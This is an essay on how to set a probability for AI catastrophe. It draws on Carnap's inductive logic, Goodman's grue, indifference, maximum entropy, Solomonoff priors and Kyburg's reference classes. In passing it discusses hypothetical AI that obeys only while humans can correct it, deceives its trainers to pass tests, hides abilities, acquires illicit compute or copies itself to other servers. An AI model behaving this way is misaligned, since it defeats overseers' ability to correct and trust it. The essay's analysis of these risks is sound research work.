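The evidence is the same in every column. Carnap thought that a property's probability should depend on how many of the basic kinds it covers, and he criticised the French mathematician Laplace for ignoring this by giving every property an initial probability of 1/2. Carnap was right about dice, since "four or more" covers three faces and "six" covers one. But a die has six faces however we describe it, whereas nobody knows how many kinds of AI catastrophe there are, or what would make one list of them correct. Giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior would not avoid the problem, because a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another.

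Two further axioms look attractive as ways to remove this dependence on words. The first requires the probabilities to stay the same if we exchange any complete description of an individual for any other. The second requires them to stay the same if we add a predicate that neither the hypothesis nor the evidence contains. The function c* violates the second axiom. Suppose we add the predicate "made in California" to the language about the three models. There are now four kinds of model, two of which obey, and the probability that c obeys, given that a did, falls from 2/3 to (1 + 2)/(1 + 4), or 3/5. With ten predicates in the language, it would be barely above 1/2.

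Terrence Fine (1973), in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, concluded that no confirmation function satisfies both axioms along with Carnap's basic ones, but a function from the λ-continuum does if λ stays the same in every language. With λ = 2, for example, the probability that c obeys is 2/3 whether or not the language has a word for California. Fine was right, however, that attractive symmetries can conflict. Before any evidence, a quiet year has a probability of 1/2 if it and a catastrophe are equally probable, but 1/4 if it and each of the three kinds of catastrophe are equally probable. No function can give both answers, and the symmetry of individuals does not determine which to choose.

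Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, added that scientists change their language as they learn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, new predicates change the values of c, so scientific progress can overturn the theory that was supposed to measure how well evidence supports scientific hypotheses. Carnap accepted that the degree of confirmation is relative to a language as well as to evidence. This is a large concession for p(doom), because Ann would have to specify both the evidence and the vocabulary behind her 2%, and Ben could choose a different vocabulary.

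### Laws, and events that must never happen

Critics also objected that c* gives general laws almost no support. Suppose there will be N models in all, and the s tested so far have all obeyed. With F as the only predicate, the probability that every model obeys is (s + 1)/(N + 1). If a hundred have obeyed and there will be a million in all, the probability is about 0.01%. If there is no limit to the number of models, the probability is 0, however many have obeyed. Yet scientists describe many laws as well confirmed, and physical laws are supposed to hold everywhere and always.

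Carnap replied that people rarely need the law itself. An engineer who uses the laws of mechanics to build a bridge needs them to hold for his bridge, not without exception throughout the universe. So Carnap measured the reliability of a law by the probability that the next case conforms to it. After a hundred models that all conform, that probability is 101/102, or about 99%. Fine also thought the zero probabilities did little harm, because he saw no use for universal statements in real problems.

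This answer works for bridges but not for existential risk. "No AI system will ever destroy humanity" is a universal statement, and people who discuss it worry about a single exception. Over an unlimited number of years, every function in the λ-continuum assigns probability 1 to at least one catastrophe, however many years have already passed without one, so a p(doom) with no date would be 100% for everyone. This result comes from how the axioms treat endless sequences and has nothing to do with AI.

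The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later constructed systems in which laws can have positive probabilities even in an infinite domain. Choosing a function from his family requires setting two parameters, one more than Carnap's requires.

### Grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a difficulty that no choice of λ removes. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. If we use "green" as a basic predicate, these observations support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, but if we use "grue", the same calculation supports the prediction that they will be blue.

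The same problem arises with shutdown orders. Suppose F applies to a model if it obeys, and G applies if it comes out before 2030 and obeys, or comes out later and disobeys. Models a and b came out in 2026 and obeyed, and c will come out in 2031. Carnap's c* gives a probability of 3/4 that c will obey if the language's basic predicate is F, but 3/4 that c will disobey if it is G. The results conflict because c* depends only on the form of the sentences, which is the same in both languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* uses Goodman's problem to illustrate why Carnap's attempt to construct a logical measure from syntax alone can be considered a failure.

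Carnap answered that basic predicates should describe only qualities, as "green" does, whereas "grue" also mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would need to mention the date to define "green". Some predicates that change with time also support good predictions. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of "at home", which meant three different places during his graduate studies, though anyone could have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day.

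G is silly because nothing important depends on the year 2030. But many people who worry about AI fear a similar hypothesis, that systems will obey while humans can correct them and stop once humans can't. Every obedient model so far fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that models will always obey, so counting obedient models cannot decide between them. Nor can we dismiss the worrying hypothesis because of its form.

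### Titelbaum's extension of the problem

Many philosophers concluded from "grue" that a formula cannot capture evidential support, and that we must assess it by careful judgement instead. Titelbaum argues that judgement faces the same problem.

Titelbaum considers an objective relation of favouring, in which evidence e favours hypothesis h1 over hypothesis h2, whoever is judging. To be useful, the relation must sometimes hold when e, h1 and h2 are logically independent, as with past sunrises and tomorrow's. He proved that any such relation has to treat some properties differently from others before the evidence comes in. Given three independent statements, he shows how to construct another language that expresses the same three propositions, but in which swapping certain predicates exchanges h1 and h2 and leaves e unchanged. In that language, e is related to both hypotheses in the same way,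 so e could not favour either of them under a relation that treated all properties alike.

The proof applies whether the judgement comes from a formula, an expert's trained intuition, or inference to the best explanation. Titelbaum says that evidence rules out some possibilities but cannot rank those that remain unless they were already ranked.

One reply is that some properties really are special. The philosopher David Lewis called these natural properties, and "green" seems a better candidate than "grue". But if we have to learn from evidence which properties are natural, we must first know what the evidence favours, which requires the list of natural properties. Titelbaum argues that trying to work out both at once doesn't help, because a procedure that reached the right answer from every starting point would need a built-in preference for some properties.

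This leaves a defender of objective support with two options. She can say that we know the special properties without evidence. Titelbaum admits he can't rule this out, but notes how much such judgements have changed. Aristotle thought it natural for inanimate things to move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it, a distinction as odd as "grue" to a modern physicist. Her other option is to say that the support relation exists but nobody can tell when it holds. Titelbaum thinks this gets the history of science wrong, because the followers of Copernicus could tell that the evidence favoured their view, even though they were badly mistaken about the fundamental properties of the heavens.

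He concludes that support depends on something besides the evidence and the two hypotheses, which might be a person's language, her theory of which properties are natural, or her prior. Two people with the same evidence may then reasonably reach different conclusions.

The mathematical result is hard to avoid, but the inference from it to this conclusion is less secure. A defender of objective support can appeal to insight, as in the reply to Ramsey, and say that people simply see that "green" is a better basis for prediction than "grue". This reply works for emeralds, where everyone agrees, but helps little in cases where people disagree.

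Titelbaum's argument also threatens the more modest claim that people perceive comparisons even if they don't perceive numbers. On his view, the sceptic and the worried expert agree about the model that hid a dangerous ability because they already classify the episode as deception rather than, say, odd text output. But this limits how much his conclusion helps a personalist. If the fourth thing is a language or a biology that Ann and Ben share, the evidence may favour the same hypotheses for both of them, and one of them may still be wrong. Both can be right only if it is something more personal, such as a prior.

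### What Carnap came to accept

Carnap kept expanding the class of functions he considered adequate. His last system, published after his death, has parameters for how wide a property is and how similar two properties are, so that observing one shade of blue can support predictions about a neighbouring shade. Each extension made the theory more realistic but added parameters whose values had to be chosen. His student Richard Jeffrey later adopted the personalist position.

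Carnap distinguished a person's credences at a particular time from what he called credibility, the function she would start from before she had any evidence. He agreed with de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey in not requiring symmetry of credences in general, since "a nonsymmetric credence function may still be rational", but he continued to require it of credibility. He wanted the starting point to meet standards of rationality beyond the probability axioms, though he no longer expected those standards to leave only one function.

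Carnap also openly acknowledged that the reasons for accepting the axioms of inductive logic are "based upon our intuitive judgments concerning inductive validity". He had set out to replace Keynes's insight with calculation, and he succeeded for a given language and function. Once both are specified, anyone can calculate how strongly Fa supports Fc without having to perceive it. But choosing the language and the function still takes the kind of insight that Ramsey said he did not have.

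The programme still has defenders. Patrick Maher has answered several of the standard objections, and argues that Carnap's probabilities count as logical because we can define them in purely mathematical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is not enough, since the same is true of measures that treat individuals unequally. It instead defends Carnap's systems on the ground that they make explicit the assumptions that every method of induction needs. This is useful, because someone who had to write down a value of λ before stating a p(doom) would at least discover how much of the answer came from λ. But the benefit comes from stating assumptions explicitly, which a personalist can also do.

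Carnap's inductive logic is a long way from even representing actual reports about AI. He worked it out most fully for languages with predicates for properties but not for relations, so they could not express that one model copied itself to another company's server. Fine also pointed out that these languages cannot describe numerical measurements, which would exclude most of what laboratories publish about their models.

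Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská have extended many of Carnap's results to languages with relations, in a field now known as pure inductive logic. They and their colleagues ask what a rational agent should believe if she knows nothing about her world, and study which principles of symmetry, relevance and learning are consistent with one another. No function satisfies all the principles that people have found attractive, so anyone who wants a single correct prior needs a reason to reject some of them.

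## Other attempts to fix the prior: indifference, maximum entropy and simplicity

The principle of indifference is an older and simpler rule that is also meant to give everyone the same prior. It treats possibilities as equally probable if no evidence favours one over another. Keynes gave the principle its name, but Laplace had worked with the same idea a century earlier. He divided the number of equally possible cases that included an event by the total number of cases, so a die has a probability of 3/6 of landing on an even number.

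The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the principle of indifference may be circular. People always know something about coins and dice, so in practice the principle applies when the evidence is evenly balanced. But the obvious definition of evenly balanced evidence is evidence that makes the outcomes equally probable. Keynes admitted that the principle could not replace judgement. When we draw from an urn of black and white balls, we assume that colour makes no difference to which ball we draw. We would not assume this if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we drew with a magnet. Keynes thought that recognising which differences are irrelevant takes direct insight, so the principle offers little to a reader who sided with Ramsey.

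### Dividing the possibilities

Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour has no reason to think it red rather than not red, so "red" gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" and "blue" get 1/2 each, and the three add up to more than 1. Keynes traced the problem to the fact that "not red" divides into further alternatives of the same kind as "red". In his version of the principle, which Peden sets out as a list of conditions, the alternatives must exclude one another, have the same logical form, and not divide into further alternatives that also meet the conditions.

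This restriction can prevent us from learning from experience. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white. We could assign equal probability to the five possible numbers of black balls or to the sixteen ways of colouring the individual balls. Keynes chose the colourings, because "two are black" divides into six of them. But then the fourth ball still has a probability of 1/2 of being black after three black balls have been drawn. Carnap later rejected the same equal weights for this reason.

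The restriction also gives no answer where the possibilities form a continuum. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. Indifference about the length of the side gives 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so indifference about the area of a face gives 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so indifference about volume gives 1/8. Anyone ignorant of the length is equally ignorant of the area and the volume. Keynes's condition doesn't settle which to use, because every interval divides into smaller ones.

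### Counting ways to survive

The same thing happens with p(doom). If each of the four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe has an even chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, p(doom) is 6.25%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) treats the even chances as a result of indifference and then divides the possibilities more finely.

The last layer is oversight, which means detecting and disabling dangerous systems. Some methods use other AI systems, and Grossi assumes these fail if nobody can give AI safe goals. He divides the 50% for oversight equally between methods that need safe AI and methods that don't, and keeps only the share for the latter. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research, which has also failed by this stage. Finally, he allows for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. The table lists his results beneath those from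 two cruder ways of applying indifference.

| Possibilities treated alike | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Doom or survival | 50% |
| Five endings: one of the four layers saves humanity, or none does | 20% |
| Success or failure at each of the four layers | 6.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of oversight | 9.4% |
| The same, with three kinds of oversight | 10.4% |
| Four layers and one unknown layer | 3.1% |
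| Four layers and four unknown layers | 0.39% |

The rise from 6.25% to 9.4% is open to question. The 50% for oversight was already conditional on the failure to give AI safe goals, so someone who chose that figure could say she had already excluded methods that need safe AI. But indifference alone doesn't show whether she or Grossi is right. Grossi concludes that, because of the unknown layers, there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range for p(doom), except conditional on some assumption about those layers. This seems right for someone who has only indifference to go on. Keynes would also have given no number, since nobody has a list of futures that cannot be divided further.

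Some arguments count possible minds instead of possible futures. On this reasoning, training will probably produce an AI that deceives its trainers, because a deceptive AI could have almost any goal, whereas an honest one needs a fairly specific goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel case. In one experiment, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Hardly any of these functions gets even half of the other sums right, so a network chosen at random from them would almost certainly fail on new sums, but real networks succeed.

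So counting functions is a bad way to predict what training produces once we know something about training. Someone who knew nothing about it could still reasonably have thought that failure on new sums was a serious possibility. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, compares these counts to a puzzle about a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose the chord by its endpoints, by a point along a radius, or by its midpoint. One reader objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The author replied that most DNA sequences for an animal cleverer than a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that predicting which goals training produces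 depends almost entirely on finding out what the selection process favours.

The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to defend indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. In the cube factory, we would ask which quantity the machinery controls. For AI, we could count goals if goals explain behaviour, but Belrose and Pope think talk of an AI's goals only summarises its behaviour. In either case, applying Huemer's rule requires information about causes, which a truly ignorant person doesn't have.

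### Jaynes's programme

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted to turn indifference into a complete theory of reasoning with incomplete information. He built on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a claim on given information is a single real number, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of B and of A given B, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. He also required different ways of calculating the same plausibility to agree. For example, "A and B and C" must get the same value whether we first combine A with B or B with C. Given some mathematical conditions, it follows that we can rescale plausibilities so that the rule for "and" is multiplication. A similar argument, using the equivalence of "not not A" and A, leads to the usual rule for "not".

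Cox's theorem gives a reason to obey the probability axioms that doesn't depend on bets, which is an advantage when the subject is the end of the world. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a counterexample to the theorem as Cox stated it, though versions with further assumptions avoid the problem. Keynes would have rejected Cox's first assumption, since he denied that every probability is a number. The theorem also doesn't provide a prior, so Ann's 2% and Ben's 40% are both consistent with it.

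To get a prior, Jaynes also required that equal states of knowledge receive equal probabilities. Suppose all you know is that a prize is in one of three boxes. If someone swaps the labels on the first two, your state of knowledge is the same as before, so those boxes must have the same probability. This improves on the principle of indifference because it relies on a symmetry in what you know, not merely on the lack of a reason to prefer one box.

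Jaynes applied the demand to the random chord in 1973. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if we move the circle slightly or enlarge it. Only the method that gives 1/2 meets this condition. For the cubes, we can spread the prior evenly over the logarithm of the side. People who measure volume will then agree with people who measure length, because the logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side. But this prior needs a minimum side length, since otherwise the total probability would be infinite. If the minimum is a hundredth of a foot, the probability of a side of half a foot or less is about 85%, and if it is a thousandth of a foot, about 90%.

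Catastrophe and survival are not symmetric in this way. People know a lot about both, and hardly any of it would still be true if we swapped the two words. The demand therefore implies that Ann and Ben should assign the same probability if they know the same things, but it does not determine what that probability should be.

Jaynes's other tool was the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on is

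−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is larger the more evenly the probabilities are spread. Jaynes recommended choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we know only that a die has six faces, each gets 1/6. If we also know that its average score is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, six gets about 35% and one gets about 5%, with the others in between.

The method works best in cases like the die, where the list of outcomes is beyond dispute and the average is given. Maximum entropy gives each of the five endings in the table a probability of 20%, including doom. If Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that scientific barriers will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, the other four endings, including doom, get 22.5% each. But the method can't supply her 10% or the list of five endings. With infinitely many outcomes, no perfectly even distribution exists. The Stanford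 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we must then add another constraint, and that there is no general theory of which one to add.

### Short programs

Indifference and maximum entropy don't explain why we expect to find no teapot floating between Earth and Mars. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, an essay that takes this example from Bertrand Russell, gives the traditional answer that simple hypotheses deserve higher priors. It adds that "simple" is hard to define.

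The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact definition of simplicity in the 1960s. He treated a hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gave a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, so Putnam's objection to Carnap does not apply to it.

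The length of a program depends on the programming language. Let K_U(h) be the length of the shortest program for hypothesis h in language U. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages U and V (ones that can express every computation) there is a constant c such that, for every h,

|K_U(h) − K_V(h)| ≤ c.

This is because we can run any program from one language in the other by putting a translator in front of it, and c is the length of the longer of the two translators. Mathematicians often ignore c because it stays the same however long the data become. But c can determine the answer to a single question, since a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Someone could also design a language in which her favourite hypothesis takes only a few bits, just as a speaker with "grue" as a basic word could describe grue emeralds briefly.

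Belrose and Pope make a related objection to claims that deceptive AI is probable because its goals can be simple. If an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses, then calling a hypothesis simple is just another way of calling it probable.

### Frameworks and uneventful years

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 forum essay, uses this dependence on language to argue against p(doom). Its author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give it about the same value on the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has seen one, because observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same figure. The author argues that p(doom) is not canonical, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power who uses Solomonoff's prior.

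The essay treats each framework as a programming language. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, answered with a parable about an incoming asteroid. Futures in which AI deceives and destroys us might have short programs in a language built around Yudkowsky's ideas, while futures in which institutions cope might have short programs in one built around Bostrom's. The essay also assumes that the record so far fits both groups of futures equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them stays close to 1 and the answer depends on the prior.

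Suppose doom is 90% probable given the dangerous group of futures and 1% probable given the safe group. If one language gives the dangerous group a ten-bit advantage and the other gives the safe group the same advantage, p(doom) is about 90% in the first language and 1% in the second. With a one-bit advantage each way, the figures are about 60% and 31%. Averaging over many hypotheses doesn't remove this dependence on language, because a change of language shifts the weight of a whole group at once.

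The mathematics is sound, but the first premise is a guess. The invariance theorem puts an upper limit on how much two languages can differ, whereas the argument requires them to differ a lot, and in opposite directions. Nobody has written out either framework as a language and measured the difference. The example is also poor, because Bostrom considers values of p(doom) from 1% to 99% and, as the author admits, disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how to decide what to do. Both groups of futures also have to reproduce the same history of people, companies and computers, so the programs for them will need many of the same concepts, and only concepts that just one group needs can favour either side.

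The second premise is true of only some hypotheses. If the chance of a catastrophe is h each year, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The table gives the likelihood ratio for several hypotheses compared with a hazard near zero.

| Hypothesis | Ten quiet years | Fifty quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1% every year | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.1% every year | 0.99 | 0.95 |
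| No danger until AI reaches some capability threshold, not yet reached | 1 | 1 |

Someone who began with even odds between a 10% yearly hazard and almost none should give the former a probability of about 26% after ten quiet years. The author's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched is therefore wrong about constant hazards. A high hazard makes it less probable that anyone survives to observe a tenth quiet year, which is a reason to count that year as evidence, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues against the view that this lack of observers after a catastrophe distorts estimates based on the historical record.

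But Yudkowsky and others who fear AI most expect the danger to come when AI becomes capable enough to defeat us, not as a constant hazard, so time spent below that level is no evidence against them. Progress in AI can still be evidence, though both sides in the debate could correctly cite it. Suppose Ben gives 50% to the hypothesis that there is a fatal threshold, which is equally likely to be at any of the next ten levels of capability. If AI passes four levels without a catastrophe, his probability that the threshold exists should fall to 37.5%. Yet his probability of catastrophe at the very next level should rise from 5% to 6.25%, because fewer places remain where the threshold could be.

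The author also argues that the same news can push people with different frameworks in opposite directions. If a new model discovers many security flaws in software, one person sees AI advancing faster than humans can control it, and another sees a warning that will lead to regulation. This is plausible, but it fits badly with the second premise, since news that every hypothesis predicts equally well should change nobody's mind. The disagreement may also be temporary, because someone who expects regulation should become more worried if none follows.

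The essay also discusses definitions of doom that include the word "permanent". No computer program can always decide correctly, from a finite stretch of a simulated future, whether humanity will ever recover, so two people may use tests that classify some futures differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which counts deaths over five years, avoids this problem. An event can also have a definite probability even if no finite observation would settle whether it has happened. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that it lands heads infinitely often is 1, though no finite number of tosses could confirm it.

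### Experiments on models

Experiments might distinguish between the frameworks even if years without a catastrophe don't. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares offer no testable theory. But by its own account, their central claim is that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Experiments on today's methods should bear on that claim.

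The network's success in the addition experiment is overwhelming evidence against the view that training picks at random among all the functions that fit the examples, since that view implies the network would fail on new sums. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. These networks lie close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training avoided them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases. Both results support the view that training favours general patterns. They are weaker evidence about deception, because a deceptive AI could have learned the general pattern and be using it to pass its tests. To test for deception, researchers would need an experiment in which an honest AI and a deceptive one would give different results, such as one that examines how a model arrives at its answers.

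Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* distinguishes proximate estimates, such as how often a safety technique fails, from the ultimate estimate, p(doom). Moving from the first to the second takes several judgements about unprecedented events, which is a good reason not to infer p(doom) directly from a failure rate. But a finding can change the probability of a catastrophe without determining it. It does so for everyone who thinks the probability of the finding depends on whether a catastrophe will happen, whatever their priors.

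*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly proposes that rival camps agree in advance on events that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way each event would move their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power by itself. Agreeing on such an event constrains their estimates even before anyone looks for it, because a catastrophe can't be more probable than something it requires. If Ben accepts that AI can't cause a catastrophe without first doing this, and gives it a 25% chance of happening by 2100, he can't keep his 40% estimate.

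## Kyburg's evidential probability and the choice of reference class for AI risk

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg (1928–2007) tried to do without priors. He had written his doctoral thesis on Keynes and his Cambridge contemporaries, and he agreed with Keynes that a probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. But he thought the evidence must include a known frequency, such as the proportion of people whom a vaccine protects. *Evidential Probability*, a chapter of Kyburg and Teng's book *Uncertain Inference* (2001), sets out the last version of a theory that Kyburg had developed over forty years.

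### From frequencies to single cases

Kyburg's basic step is direct inference, which uses a frequency in a group to assign a probability to one member. If 95% of the balls in a box are red, and all you know about ball A is that it is in the box, then the probability that A is red is 0.95. As with Broad's poisoned man, more information can change the probability, so Kyburg's evidential probability is always relative to K, the set of all statements a person accepts.

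People seldom know exact frequencies, so Kyburg used intervals. Suppose K contains only the information that between 65% and 75% of the balls are red, and H is the claim that a ball drawn at random will be red. In *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, Peden (2017) writes the probability of H as EP(H | K) = [0.65, 0.75]. If K contains no useful frequency, the interval is [0, 1], whereas the principle of indifference would give ½. One of Peden's examples is the claim that Borneo will have more rain than the Amazon in the year 250,000. Even here there is a frequency of sorts, because everything belongs to a class that contains only itself, where the frequency must be either 0% or 100%.

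Kyburg's account also has to explain how anyone learns a frequency in the first place. *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* contrasts direct inference with inverse inference, which goes from a sample to the whole population and which seemed to require a prior. Kyburg avoids the need for a prior by using the mathematical fact that, whatever the proportion of red balls in a very large population, at least about 95% of random samples of a thousand will come within three percentage points of it. So unless K contains some reason to think a particular sample unusual, the probability that it comes that close is about 0.95 or more. If that is high enough, a person may accept that the proportion in the population is within three points of the proportion in her sample.

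### The reference class problem

Suppose someone wants to know how likely her laptop is to last four years. She may know one frequency for laptops in general, another for that brand, and a third for laptops in hot climates. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probabilities as frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. He saw that this advice does not always give an answer. The laptop's owner may have good statistics for the brand and for the climate but none for the two combined, and neither class is narrower than the other.

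Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that nearly everybody has this problem, not only people who define probabilities as Reichenbach did. Someone who believes in logical probabilities has to choose the evidence, and someone who believes in physical chances has to say what kind of set-up has the chance. Strict personalists avoid the problem because they accept any coherent probabilities, but Hájek thinks such a permissive theory cannot tell anyone what to expect. He proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The laptop then has one probability of lasting given its brand and another given the climate, but no unconditional probability of lasting.

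Keynes would have agreed. But the owner knows both the brand and the climate, so she needs the probability given both, and her statistics cover them only separately. Kyburg (1991), in a paper also called *Evidential Probability*, offered rules for such cases.

### Kyburg's rules

Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. In Peden's examples, [0.5, 0.6] conflicts with both [0.65, 0.7] and [0.55, 0.7], but [0.57, 0.63] does not conflict with [0.5, 0.66]. The final version of the theory has three rules, which a person applies in order.

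Sharpening by richness comes first. If a frequency that takes account of the whole procedure conflicts with one that ignores part of it, the rule discards the second. Suppose twenty cards, ten of them black, are split into a pile of sixteen that contains all the black cards and a pile of four. You toss a coin to choose a pile and then draw a card from it at random. Half the cards are black, but this procedure produces a black card only ½ × 10/16, or about 31%, of the time, so the probability of drawing one is about 0.31. This rule allows ordinary Bayesian calculation wherever known frequencies supply the priors.

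The next rule, sharpening by specificity, applies when two frequencies conflict and one class lies wholly inside the other. It discards the frequency for the wider class. Lions might attack their handlers in less than 1% of encounters, and very hungry lions in more than 75%. A handler who knows that her lion is very hungry should use the second figure.

Sharpening by precision applies to the intervals that remain. If one interval lies inside all the others, it is the probability. For example, if between 50% and 66% of full-time workers and between 57% and 63% of graduates voted at the last election, the probability that a graduate in full-time work voted is [0.57, 0.63]. If the intervals conflict, the probability is the shortest interval that covers them all. If the figures were instead 50% to 60% for workers and 65% to 70% for graduates, the probability would be [0.5, 0.7].

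### Applying the rules to advanced AI

Let H be the claim that humanity dies out because of advanced AI. Advanced AI would be a new technology and arguably also a more capable competitor. To use invented frequencies, suppose that between 0% and 2% of new technologies end the species that made them, and that between 10% and 60% of species die out after a more capable competitor arrives.

The frequencies for the two reference classes, technologies and competitors, conflict. Richness does not resolve the conflict, because nobody has a frequency for things that belong to both classes. Specificity does not resolve it either, because most technologies do not compete with their makers and most competitors are not technologies, so neither class contains the other. That leaves precision, which gives the shortest interval covering both frequencies, EP(H | K) = [0, 0.6].

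Ann's 2% and Ben's 40% both lie in this interval. Perhaps Ann was thinking of earlier technologies, and Ben was thinking of what happened to other species. For Kyburg, neither number is the probability of H, because their evidence does not support a single exact number.

Collecting statistics on another class, however precise its frequency, will leave the interval unchanged or widen it, unless that class is more specific than one of the first two. A new interval could replace both of the conflicting ones only if it lay inside both, which is impossible because they do not overlap. A class that gave [0.7, 0.9], for example, would make the result [0, 0.9].

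We could also use a more specific class than either, technologies that are more capable than their makers in every respect that matters for competition. This class has no members yet, so we know only that its frequency lies in [0, 1]. That interval contains both of the others and conflicts with neither, so the rule of specificity does not apply, and the rule of precision discards it. The result is still [0, 0.6]. It seems right that a lack of data about such systems should not erase what we know about technologies and competitors, but as a result, the class people most want to know about has no effect on the answer.

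Suppose we build the first n such systems and none causes human extinction. If we can treat them as a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency of extinction runs from 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Harmless systems so far | Interval for the narrowest class | Result of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.6] |
| 1 | [0, 0.95] | [0, 0.6] |
| 3 | [0, 0.63] | [0, 0.6] |
| 4 | [0, 0.53] | [0, 0.02] |

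After the fourth harmless system, the interval for the narrowest class is [0, 0.53], which for the first time does not contain [0.1, 0.6]. The two intervals therefore conflict, and we discard [0.1, 0.6] because the narrowest class is more specific. The remaining intervals, [0, 0.53] and [0, 0.02], do not conflict, so we use the more precise one. The fourth system was hardly more informative than the third, yet it lowers the upper limit from 60% to 2% because the method treats conflict as all or nothing.

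### Which classes people have used

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no real statistics could replace the invented ones. They admit that the relevance of past cases is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have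 been.

They mention three reference classes that people have tried: animal species that died out, earlier transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. In their view, none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers can use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

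They are right about those two uncertainties, but a reference class that is useless for one step of an argument can be useful for another. We can't learn from extinct animals whether AI will become more capable than people, but we can learn something about what can happen to a species once a more capable one competes with it. The cases do differ from AI in that the competitors were other animals and the extinct species had not built them.

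In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal considers estimating the risk of extinction by extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused, as one can from deaths in terrorist attacks. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and the method would probably give a very low probability of extinction. But that probability would apply to today's AI, and people are worried about later systems.

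Counting only catastrophes would give a wide interval rather than a low probability. On the same 95% standard, the 76 years from 1950 to 2026 without an AI catastrophe are compatible with any yearly frequency from 0 to 3.9%. Over the 74 years to 2100, that makes the probability of at least one catastrophe [0, 0.95]. Carnap's formula gave exact answers from the same record only once a value of λ was chosen, and those answers ranged from about 3% to 99.7%.

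Forecasters' track records can also supply a frequency. If about 1% of the events to which good forecasters gave a 1% probability have happened, then an AI catastrophe to which they give 1% also has a probability of about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the reference class problem returns here, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something so different. They add that a track record is poor evidence of whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom reports it accurately while the other never reports less than 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, a common scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to reliably favour the accurate one. If they answer the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone's record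 contains.

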